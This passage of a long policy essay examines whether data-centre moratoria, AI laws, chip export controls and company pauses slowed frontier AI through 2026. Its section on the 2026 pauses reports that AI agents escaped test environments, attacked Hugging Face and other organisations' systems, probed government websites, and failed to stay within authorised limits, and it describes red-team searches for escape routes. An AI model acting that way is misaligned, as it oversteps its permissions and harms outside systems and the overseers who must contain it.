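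Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory spends $60 billion in one year and earns $40 billion, and that its costs then triple every year while its revenue doubles. Investors would have to provide $20 billion in the first year, $100 billion in the second and $380 billion in the third. Few companies could raise $380 billion in a year, so the laboratory would have to build its next models more slowly. Customers who are slow to adopt AI could therefore start to delay the most advanced models within two or three years of revenue falling behind costs, though they have not done so yet.

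## Limits on data centres in the United States in 2026

AI companies had little trouble raising money in 2026, but they also needed somewhere to put their chips. Training a leading model spreads one calculation over many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so developers prefer one large site or a few linked ones. An advanced AI chip draws roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so half a million of them need 750 to 1,000 megawatts (MW), or 0.75 to 1 gigawatt (GW). A company building a data centre usually needs zoning approval from a town or county, environmental permits from the state, water, and a connection to the electricity grid. The officials who grant these seldom have authority over AI, but they can delay the data centres it runs in.

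### Maine, New York and Texas

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. In her veto message, she called a moratorium "appropriate" but objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million project in the town of Jay (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). The developers planned to reuse a closed paper mill there and expected to create at least 100 permanent jobs. Nearly all Democratic legislators had supported the bill, but *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that its backers were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reported that the state did end its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council.

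New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, but on 14 July she issued an executive order imposing the first statewide pause to take effect. The pause lasts until state officials finish a study of data centres' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul has said the study will take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order contains no deadline.

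The order applies only to sites of 50 MW or more, while the bill's moratorium starts at 20 MW. But the order can cover some projects that the bill would exempt. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the bill exempts any site where construction has begun, whereas the order exempts only those whose applications for state permits were complete by 14 July. The order does not apply to sites that need only local permits.

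The bill would also impose duties that outlast the pause. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) lists separate electricity rates, rising shares of renewable power, wage rules and payments to host communities. These could eventually be more expensive for developers than waiting a year, much as accumulated rules raised costs for builders of nuclear reactors. On 2 December the bill was on its way to Hochul's desk, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). If she leaves it unsigned for 30 days, it lapses, according to *New York Legislature Passes First-In-The-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor's Signature* (Mintz, 2026).

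Texas matters much more to the industry. By August, more than 1,800 projects, most of them data centres, had asked to connect to its main grid. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) put their combined requests at 474 GW, about five times the most power the grid had ever supplied at once. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had wanted Texas to be the centre of AI development, ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped approving connections for large data centres the same day.

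On 21 September Abbott also halted state environmental permits for data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that the campaign group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some, and that officials then shut down the automatic system responsible. The state began issuing environmental permits again on 16 November, which led to stories that Texas had lifted its freeze. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* corrects those stories, reporting that by 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. ERCOT's reports on the audit were due by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss them a week later.

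| Measure | What it covers | What falls outside it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill (vetoed) | State and local permits for sites of 20 MW or more | Smaller sites, but not the Jay project | To 1 November 2027 |
| New York order (in force) | Discretionary state environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Completed applications, local permits, and sites mainly for research, education, medicine or manufacturing | Until the study is finished, perhaps a year |
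| New York bill (awaiting the governor) | Permits for sites of 20 MW or more | Sites under construction, permit renewals, and the same kinds of use as the order | One year |
| Texas grid pause (not known to have ended) | Planning study for large users, and approval to switch on data centres of 75 MW or more | Probably counties outside the main grid and sites that generate all their own power | No fixed end |
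| Texas permit halt (ended) | State environmental permits for data centres | Permits from other bodies | Eight weeks |

### Local pauses and the November elections

Cities and counties acted faster than the states. By August, most states had at least one local government that had moved to pause new data centres, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Most of these pauses are temporary and are meant to give officials time to write rules. Oakland, California, chose 45 days, and Denton, Texas, chose 90.

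The most significant local vote may have been in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world. Its board voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. In California, La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June, but the figure comes from a group that supports such measures and includes proposals as well as decisions.

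In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and all but one of the results restricted them. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports an average margin of 49 percentage points. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a project was already under way and local leaders argued that restrictions would reduce revenue. Places that hold such votes usually have an organised opposition already, so these results exaggerate how hostile the average town is. But national polls found large majorities against a data centre in the respondent's own community, from 65 per cent in an August survey to 76 per cent in NBC's exit poll.

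NBC also found that 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. These figures don't measure how many votes the issue changed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. The economy and high prices worried voters more than data centres did.

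The election results will affect policy, whatever caused them. Democrats won control of Congress, and in Texas Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on building data centres in the state. In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised that on her first day in office she will pause new large projects until the state adopts rules for the industry. Legislators are discussing a separate moratorium of perhaps 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session*. The state is home to Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI. One legislator who helped make the project possible now supports a moratorium, and another worries that her colleagues will lose interest after the elections.

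Democrats in Arizona also plan to take up a moratorium in January 2027. The state's earlier pause in tax exemptions for data centres shows how a delay before a restriction takes effect can undermine it. Boan reports in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027* that officials approved 107 applications before the three-year pause began. John Kavanagh, a senior Republican, said the new proposal would probably make no difference, because the state could not stop the more than 100 data centres already in the pipeline. Attorney General Kris Mayes hopes to stop some of them with nuisance and antitrust law.

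### Why people object and what the law allows

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents the August survey, which asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Of the answers, 28 per cent mentioned environmental harm, such as the use of scarce water. Another 15 per cent mentioned quality of life, including noise, 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the companies behind it, and 10 per cent cited utility bills.

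The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. East Idaho News' *Data center battles started in the states. Now it's Congress under siege* (2026) reports that in May the Congressional Research Service found "little evidence" that data centres were affecting electricity rates nationwide. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes a later Cornell University study, which found that data centres had raised wholesale prices unevenly, most of all where the grid was already stretched, and that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost. Both findings can be right, since a national average can hide a sharp local rise.

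The mixture of motives affects how long the opposition will last. A company can answer complaints about bills or water by paying for its own power plant and using a closed cooling system, and many have offered to do so. It can do much less to satisfy people who don't want AI at all. CBS News found that a majority of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and that those voters opposed having a data centre in their community.

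Opponents also face legal limits. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), which offers developers arguments to use in court, argues that a permanent local ban would almost certainly fail as an illegal exclusion of a lawful business. Courts tend to accept a pause of up to about 12 months while officials write rules. A developer who has spent heavily on construction can also claim that a pause takes its property without compensation, or that officials are applying new rules retroactively.

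Courts have decided few cases on data centres so far. In May and June, developers sued Hill County in Texas, Eagan in Minnesota and Urbana in Ohio. The Eagan developer argues that only the state's utility regulator may limit electricity demand. If the courts follow the usual rules, local pauses will be short and will mostly affect projects at an early stage. Those projects would not have opened for at least a year anyway, so the pauses will have little effect on the supply of compute in 2027.

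### How much capacity the limits have held up

The most quoted estimate of how local opposition affects data centres comes from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026).

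These figures are good evidence that opposition is growing but poor evidence of how much computing power it has delayed or prevented. They count a project delayed by two months the same as one that is cancelled. Developers also often approach several towns before building in one, so a project cancelled in one town may be built in another. The tracker sells its reports to people worried about political risk, so it has some interest in the risk looking large.

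The $130 billion could represent anything from about 2 to 13 GW of capacity, depending on what the developers included in their announcements. By common industry estimates, a gigawatt of data centre costs roughly $10–15 billion without chips and $35–60 billion with them.

Requests for electricity are a better starting point, though they exaggerate in the other direction. When ERCOT sorted the Texas requests in September, it conditionally placed 66.4 GW (about 13 per cent of the total) in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302.2 GW from its first study. The head of the state's utility commission had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

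Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, an average of about 20 GW. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected that share to double or triple by 2028. If total electricity consumption stayed level, data centres' average demand would grow by roughly 4 to 8 GW a year.

New York had nearly 12 GW of large projects waiting for connections in May. If 13 per cent of that capacity is as likely to be built as the top tier of projects in Texas, New York's order affects about 1.6 GW. Even if all of those projects were delayed by a year, the delayed capacity would equal at most a few months of national growth, and in practice less, because the projects would have opened over several years.

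The Texas pause is larger. If the top tier would have opened evenly over six years, at 11 GW a year, a pause of nearly four months would have delayed a little under 4 GW by up to four months. This estimate is probably too high, because 11 GW a year in Texas alone exceeds the laboratory's forecast for the whole country. Either many top-tier projects will never open or the forecast is out of date.

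The effect of a four-month pause depends largely on how many sites were ready to switch on. A project still being planned may lose nothing if its developer can use the time to order equipment. A finished building full of chips loses a day of use for each day it waits, and the chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. ERCOT's sorting counts requests, so it does not distinguish between planned and finished sites.

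On these rough figures, the limits had probably postponed a few gigawatts of capacity by December 2026, nearly all of it in Texas, and mostly by months. They had permanently removed much less.

### Other places and other sources of power

Developers who meet resistance can move, and some places still want them. In May, commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, unanimously approved resolutions supporting a 40,000-acre campus while residents booed. Donald Trump has said that projects Texas or California refuse will go to West Virginia, according to Business Today's *'Tremendous tax'*. The industry also warns towns considering a ban that projects will go elsewhere.

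There is much less evidence that specific projects have moved because of a ban. The developers of a $580 million project in Prosper, Texas, withdrew their proposal in September after a planning commission voted 7–0 against it, but CBS News does not report that they found another site. Google plans to invest $15 billion in Finland, and Meta and Anthropic have plans in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. These plans do not show that American moratoria drove the companies out, because American companies also build abroad for other reasons, such as foreign laws on where data must be kept.

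Developers can also avoid relying on the grid by generating power on site. In March, technology companies signed pledges at the White House to build, bring or buy their own supply, according to *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026). Sites running entirely on their own power might escape the Texas audit, as might those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). In Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), lawyers advised developers in a hurry to consider such alternatives.

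Generating power on site makes data centres less dependent on the grid operator but more dependent on environmental officials. Gas turbines also need environmental permits, so the September halt probably blocked this route for eight weeks. New Mexico's legislators are discussing clean-energy rules for data centres that generate their own power.

### Attempts to override the limits

At least nine states have considered bills in the past two years to curb local control of data centres or AI, according to Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block Their Efforts*, and West Virginia has passed one. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) expresses doubt that many will follow. States have successfully overridden local limits on housing, but data centres are far less popular than housing.

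The federal government has not overridden the states directly. Trump and his interior secretary, Doug Burgum, have promoted building data centres on federal land, partly to bypass state and local opposition. At least a dozen Democrats have proposed or endorsed bills to forbid this, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026) in American Journal News, a partisan outlet. Republicans are divided. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican in a close race for re-election, introduced a bill in August to stop federal agencies from overriding local decisions, according to WKAR's *Barrett legislation would bar federal override of local data center decisions* (2026).

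Congress has so far concentrated on power supply. In November the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and make data centres pay for the upgrades they need. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that the next day Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on companies that build data centres abroad, but gave no details and had not yet told his own officials. If he imposed the tax, companies refused permission to build in one American state would have fewer other places to build.

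A national moratorium would remove most of the alternatives. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March, but Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance. Even if the new Congress passed it, Trump could veto it. Opponents in both parties say that a moratorium would give China the lead in AI. This is Vinge's argument from competition, and it has some force against a national moratorium, but very little against a pause in New York, because companies can build in Utah instead.

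### A brake on compute or a change of location

Whether these limits slow AI depends on which resource is scarcest, so the same local ban can have no effect on total growth in one year and reduce it in the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chipmakers can supply enough chips for 10 GW of new data centres a year, and that developers have 14 GW of sites ready. If officials block 3 GW of sites, developers still have room for every chip, and the limits change only where the data centres are built. If officials block 6 GW, developers have only 8 GW of sites left, and total growth falls by a fifth.

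The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that the restrictions are moving data centre construction elsewhere more than slowing it, except perhaps in Texas, where the pause also covers finished sites. Most pauses are short, many exempt projects already under way, and some states are competing for the business. But the restrictions have reached Texas and northern Virginia, where developers most want to build, and several states may act at once in 2027. A company that moves has to find land, apply for permits and join another queue for power, which can take years. The case for relocation would become much weaker if Texas, Arizona and New Mexico all adopted long moratoria.

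The most useful figure in 2027 will be the total capacity that developers switch on across the country, compared with what they had planned before August 2026. If the limits only move projects, the national total should roughly match those plans, with a smaller share in the restricted states and more than planned elsewhere. If the limits slow construction nationally, the total should fall short.

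A shortfall could also come from a lack of chips or customers. If sites are the problem, companies should have chips they cannot install, and the price of renting computing power should rise. A chip shortage would also raise that price, but there would be powered buildings without equipment. If there were too few customers, the price would fall.

It would also help to know what happened to the 75 projects that Data Center Watch counted in early 2026, including how many opened elsewhere and how much time they lost. Figures from Texas should arrive first, because ERCOT must decide how many sites to switch on after its audit, and Hinojosa must decide whether to stop them again.

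## Laws and voluntary pauses in frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Some institutions can act on AI models directly, unlike the officials who paused data centres. Since 2023 the European Union and several American states have passed laws on the most capable models, and the US government has restricted the chips that Chinese companies can buy. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to hold back some of their own work.

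### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level the leading models had reached by 2023. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission, test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or make it restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

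That is a serious threat to a company that wants European customers, but it applies only to sales in the EU. A company does not need the Commission's permission to train a model in Texas, use it internally and sell it outside the EU.

The Act's other main part covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The EU postponed these rules shortly before the first of them were due to apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that they will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than planned. The rules on hiring software will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree.

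The US Congress has passed no comparable law, so some states have passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety plan, issue a report with each new model, tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the rate reported in August. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that also requires outside audits.

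In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down completely. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban on dangerous releases in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it out of the final law. Both states ended up with laws that require companies to describe their precautions but give the state no general power to stop a model.

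The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. But the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, contains no government vetting. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers:

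- technical controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord does not name a common auditor or a standard testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the president's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

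Trump opposes a slowdown. He vowed that day never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, and a few days earlier he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

None of these laws and promises requires a company to get permission before training a more capable model. They may cause some delay. A developer that has to publish its safety tests has a reason to run them properly, and incident reports could give legislators grounds for stricter rules. But there is no good evidence that any of them had postponed a frontier model by December 2026.

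### Slowing a rival with export controls

The US government has been much more willing to slow AI development in China than at home. In October 2022 the Commerce Department banned the sale of the best AI chips to Chinese buyers, along with much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed a version for China with slower links between chips, and the department banned it in October 2023.

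The policy has since loosened. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a fairly advanced chip, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying American chips, and Nvidia's August 2026 forecast assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*.

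The best evidence that the chip controls hurt comes from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on chips made by Huawei, a Chinese company. The failed training run is stronger evidence than Liang's statement, because he had some reason to complain about the ban whatever its effect.

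US export controls also did not keep all advanced AI chips out of China. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 slower Nvidia chips that were legal to export when Nvidia designed them, and smugglers have brought large numbers of banned chips into the country.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap doesn't show how much export controls achieved, because Chinese companies were already behind in 2022, and without the controls they might have caught up or stayed behind for other reasons. The estimate may also understate the gap, since a follower can learn from the leader's published research and train on its models' answers. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, but nobody has shown that they have delayed them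 by years. Britain's ban on exporting textile machines was also only partly effective.

Export controls do not directly slow frontier AI development in the United States. They may even speed it up, because when chips are in short supply, those that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to American buyers.

### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pledge

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

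No laboratory paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, the same month. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A pause might therefore have had little effect on OpenAI at first, but he did not commit to one.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, still thinks a six-month pause made little sense in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable for technical research but weaker for law, because six months would have been useful to the officials still negotiating the AI Act.

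In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and adopted a policy that in effect accepts Vinge's argument from competition. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

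### The pauses of 2026

Six months later both companies were pausing anyway. OpenAI's first pause followed two events. In July a large group of its AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Early tests then suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both events. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety.

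Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had stopped some tests and some of its riskier training.

On 20 September, a configuration error gave limited internet access to an OpenAI research model that was meant to have none. OpenAI then stopped most work on its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. About a week later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

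In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of data. Pretraining will not start until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said no incident had caused the delay. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to make its behaviour more reliable.

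Several pauses in the table concern reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has a model practise tasks and strengthens whatever led to success.

| Start or announcement | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
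| August 2026 | Anthropic | External hacking tests and the riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that internal use of the models resumed on the same day. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet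 access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside, and OpenAI fixed them. It now trains its most advanced models without internet access.

That restriction may matter more than the 11 days, because a model without internet access has fewer realistic tasks to practise on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes new safety reviews at each stage of development, and OpenAI acknowledges that these requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Like the nuclear regulators' rules, the requirements followed accidents and will apply to every later project, but OpenAI can drop them at any time.

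In most of these cases, the company paused until it had made repairs and thought its systems were secure. Longer pauses would therefore probably require worse accidents, problems that are harder to fix, or someone other than the company deciding when to restart.

Anthropic's delay is closer to a deliberate slowdown, but is also partial. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei acknowledges they will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of technical staff have moved from improving the models to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following. These moves could slow the company for longer than the postponed start, unless the safety work also improves the models. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

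### "Pacing the frontier"

Employees of AI companies proposed a planned slowdown before their bosses did, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the letter's phrase in the essay he published on 12 September. He defines pacing as building AI at a balanced rate, so that companies have time to make their models safe and outsiders can confirm that they have, but he does not want companies to stop training.

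He gives two reasons for changing his mind. He says progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

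His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators as well, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, which notes that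 Nvidia sells less if its customers build fewer models.

Those who agreed also had interests at stake. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether the companies wanted a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slower race suits them because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that favour it. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators over years and out of sight, whereas the dispute over AI is very public. These motives give outsiders good reason to ask for proof. They do not settle whether a slowdown will happen, though a company that finds it profitable to slow down is more likely to do so.

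The main obstacle to voluntary pauses is that each company fears losing ground to the others. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If all the companies agreed to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. A law that bound every company would solve both problems.

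Amodei proposed one on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles, and the first three (risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators) mostly extend what the companies have already promised. The other two would restrict development itself:

- **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
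- **Capability thresholds.** An agency could block the training or use of a model that passed a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei leaves the levels to the agency.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents this and the company's other measures as experiments, with no permanent commitment.

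The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day waiting period is absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain before a critical level, so 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. The 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would add up to 12 to 18 months, though the true delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Without that access, outsiders cannot easily check whether a company is keeping to a waiting period.

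OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Greg Brockman want limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, and would raise those limits as safety methods improve. UA.News points out that they do not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

Amodei calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the American lead leaves room to slow down, and he wants tighter chip controls to protect it. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, that lead is about seven months, which is shorter than the extra year or two he hopes for. His plan would need the controls to widen the lead, or China to agree to slow down too. It might also work if Chinese companies rely so heavily on American models and research that they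 slow down when the leading American companies do.

There was little sign of such an agreement by December. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and further talks, but no limits on development. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a law like the one Amodei wants, but Trump could veto it.

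### Whether the pauses show in the capability trend

Epoch AI's index is the best long record of frontier AI progress. The scores below come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

| Model | Release | Score | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | About 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 12 |
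| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About 16 |

Progress sped up after the 2023 letter, and the laws and pledges that followed did not visibly slow it. Astra's score is weak evidence about the effect of the 2026 pauses, because OpenAI had already built the model when they began. If the August pause delayed Astra's release by two weeks, the rate of progress since GPT-5 would have been 16.4 points a year without the delay instead of 15.8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

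Pauses this short would be hard to see even in later models. At Epoch's recent trend of about 14 points a year, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points, and o1's score differs by that much between editions of Epoch's tables. Six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, but the top score jumps when a company releases a new model, and release dates are irregular. For about a year after GPT-4, no company released a clearly stronger model, even though none had agreed to pause.

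A pause at one company can also go unnoticed in a record of the whole industry. On 22 September, while OpenAI's most capable models were idle, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 58 on a separate index run by Artificial Analysis, where the best models had scored 53 earlier that month. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic released two more frontier models in November, shortly before it announced the delay to the next one. To slow the frontier, the leading companies would have to hold back at about the same time, or one would have to stop for so long that the others ran out of ideas to build on.

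Other measures are no more helpful. The research organisation METR estimates the length of tasks that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that its current tests were unreliable beyond 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached.

The effect of Anthropic's postponed pretraining should be easier to find, because a model that starts training in January instead of November will probably arrive later in 2027. But outsiders will have to trust Anthropic about when training would otherwise have started. UA.News, citing Yahoo Finance, reports that if the delay continues past January, its effects could appear in the second half of 2027.

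GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a frontier model that customers did not get on time. But a company can keep a model from the public and still let its own researchers use it. An intelligence explosion depends on that internal use, since AI systems can help build their successors without being on sale. In the September pause, OpenAI also stopped using its most capable models internally with tools such as web browsers and programming software, so for 11 days those models could do little to help build their successors.

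## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table gives the main result of each case and leaves out the exceptions.

| Case | Who resisted | What they slowed | For how long | Where | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines before 1850 | Guilds, workers and some rulers | Diffusion | Up to about 160 years | Single towns and states | Rulers withdrew their support |
| Telephone and computer networks | Regulators, incumbents and Soviet ministries | Mainly diffusion | About five years for American mobile phones | One country at a time | Courts, new funders and foreign examples |
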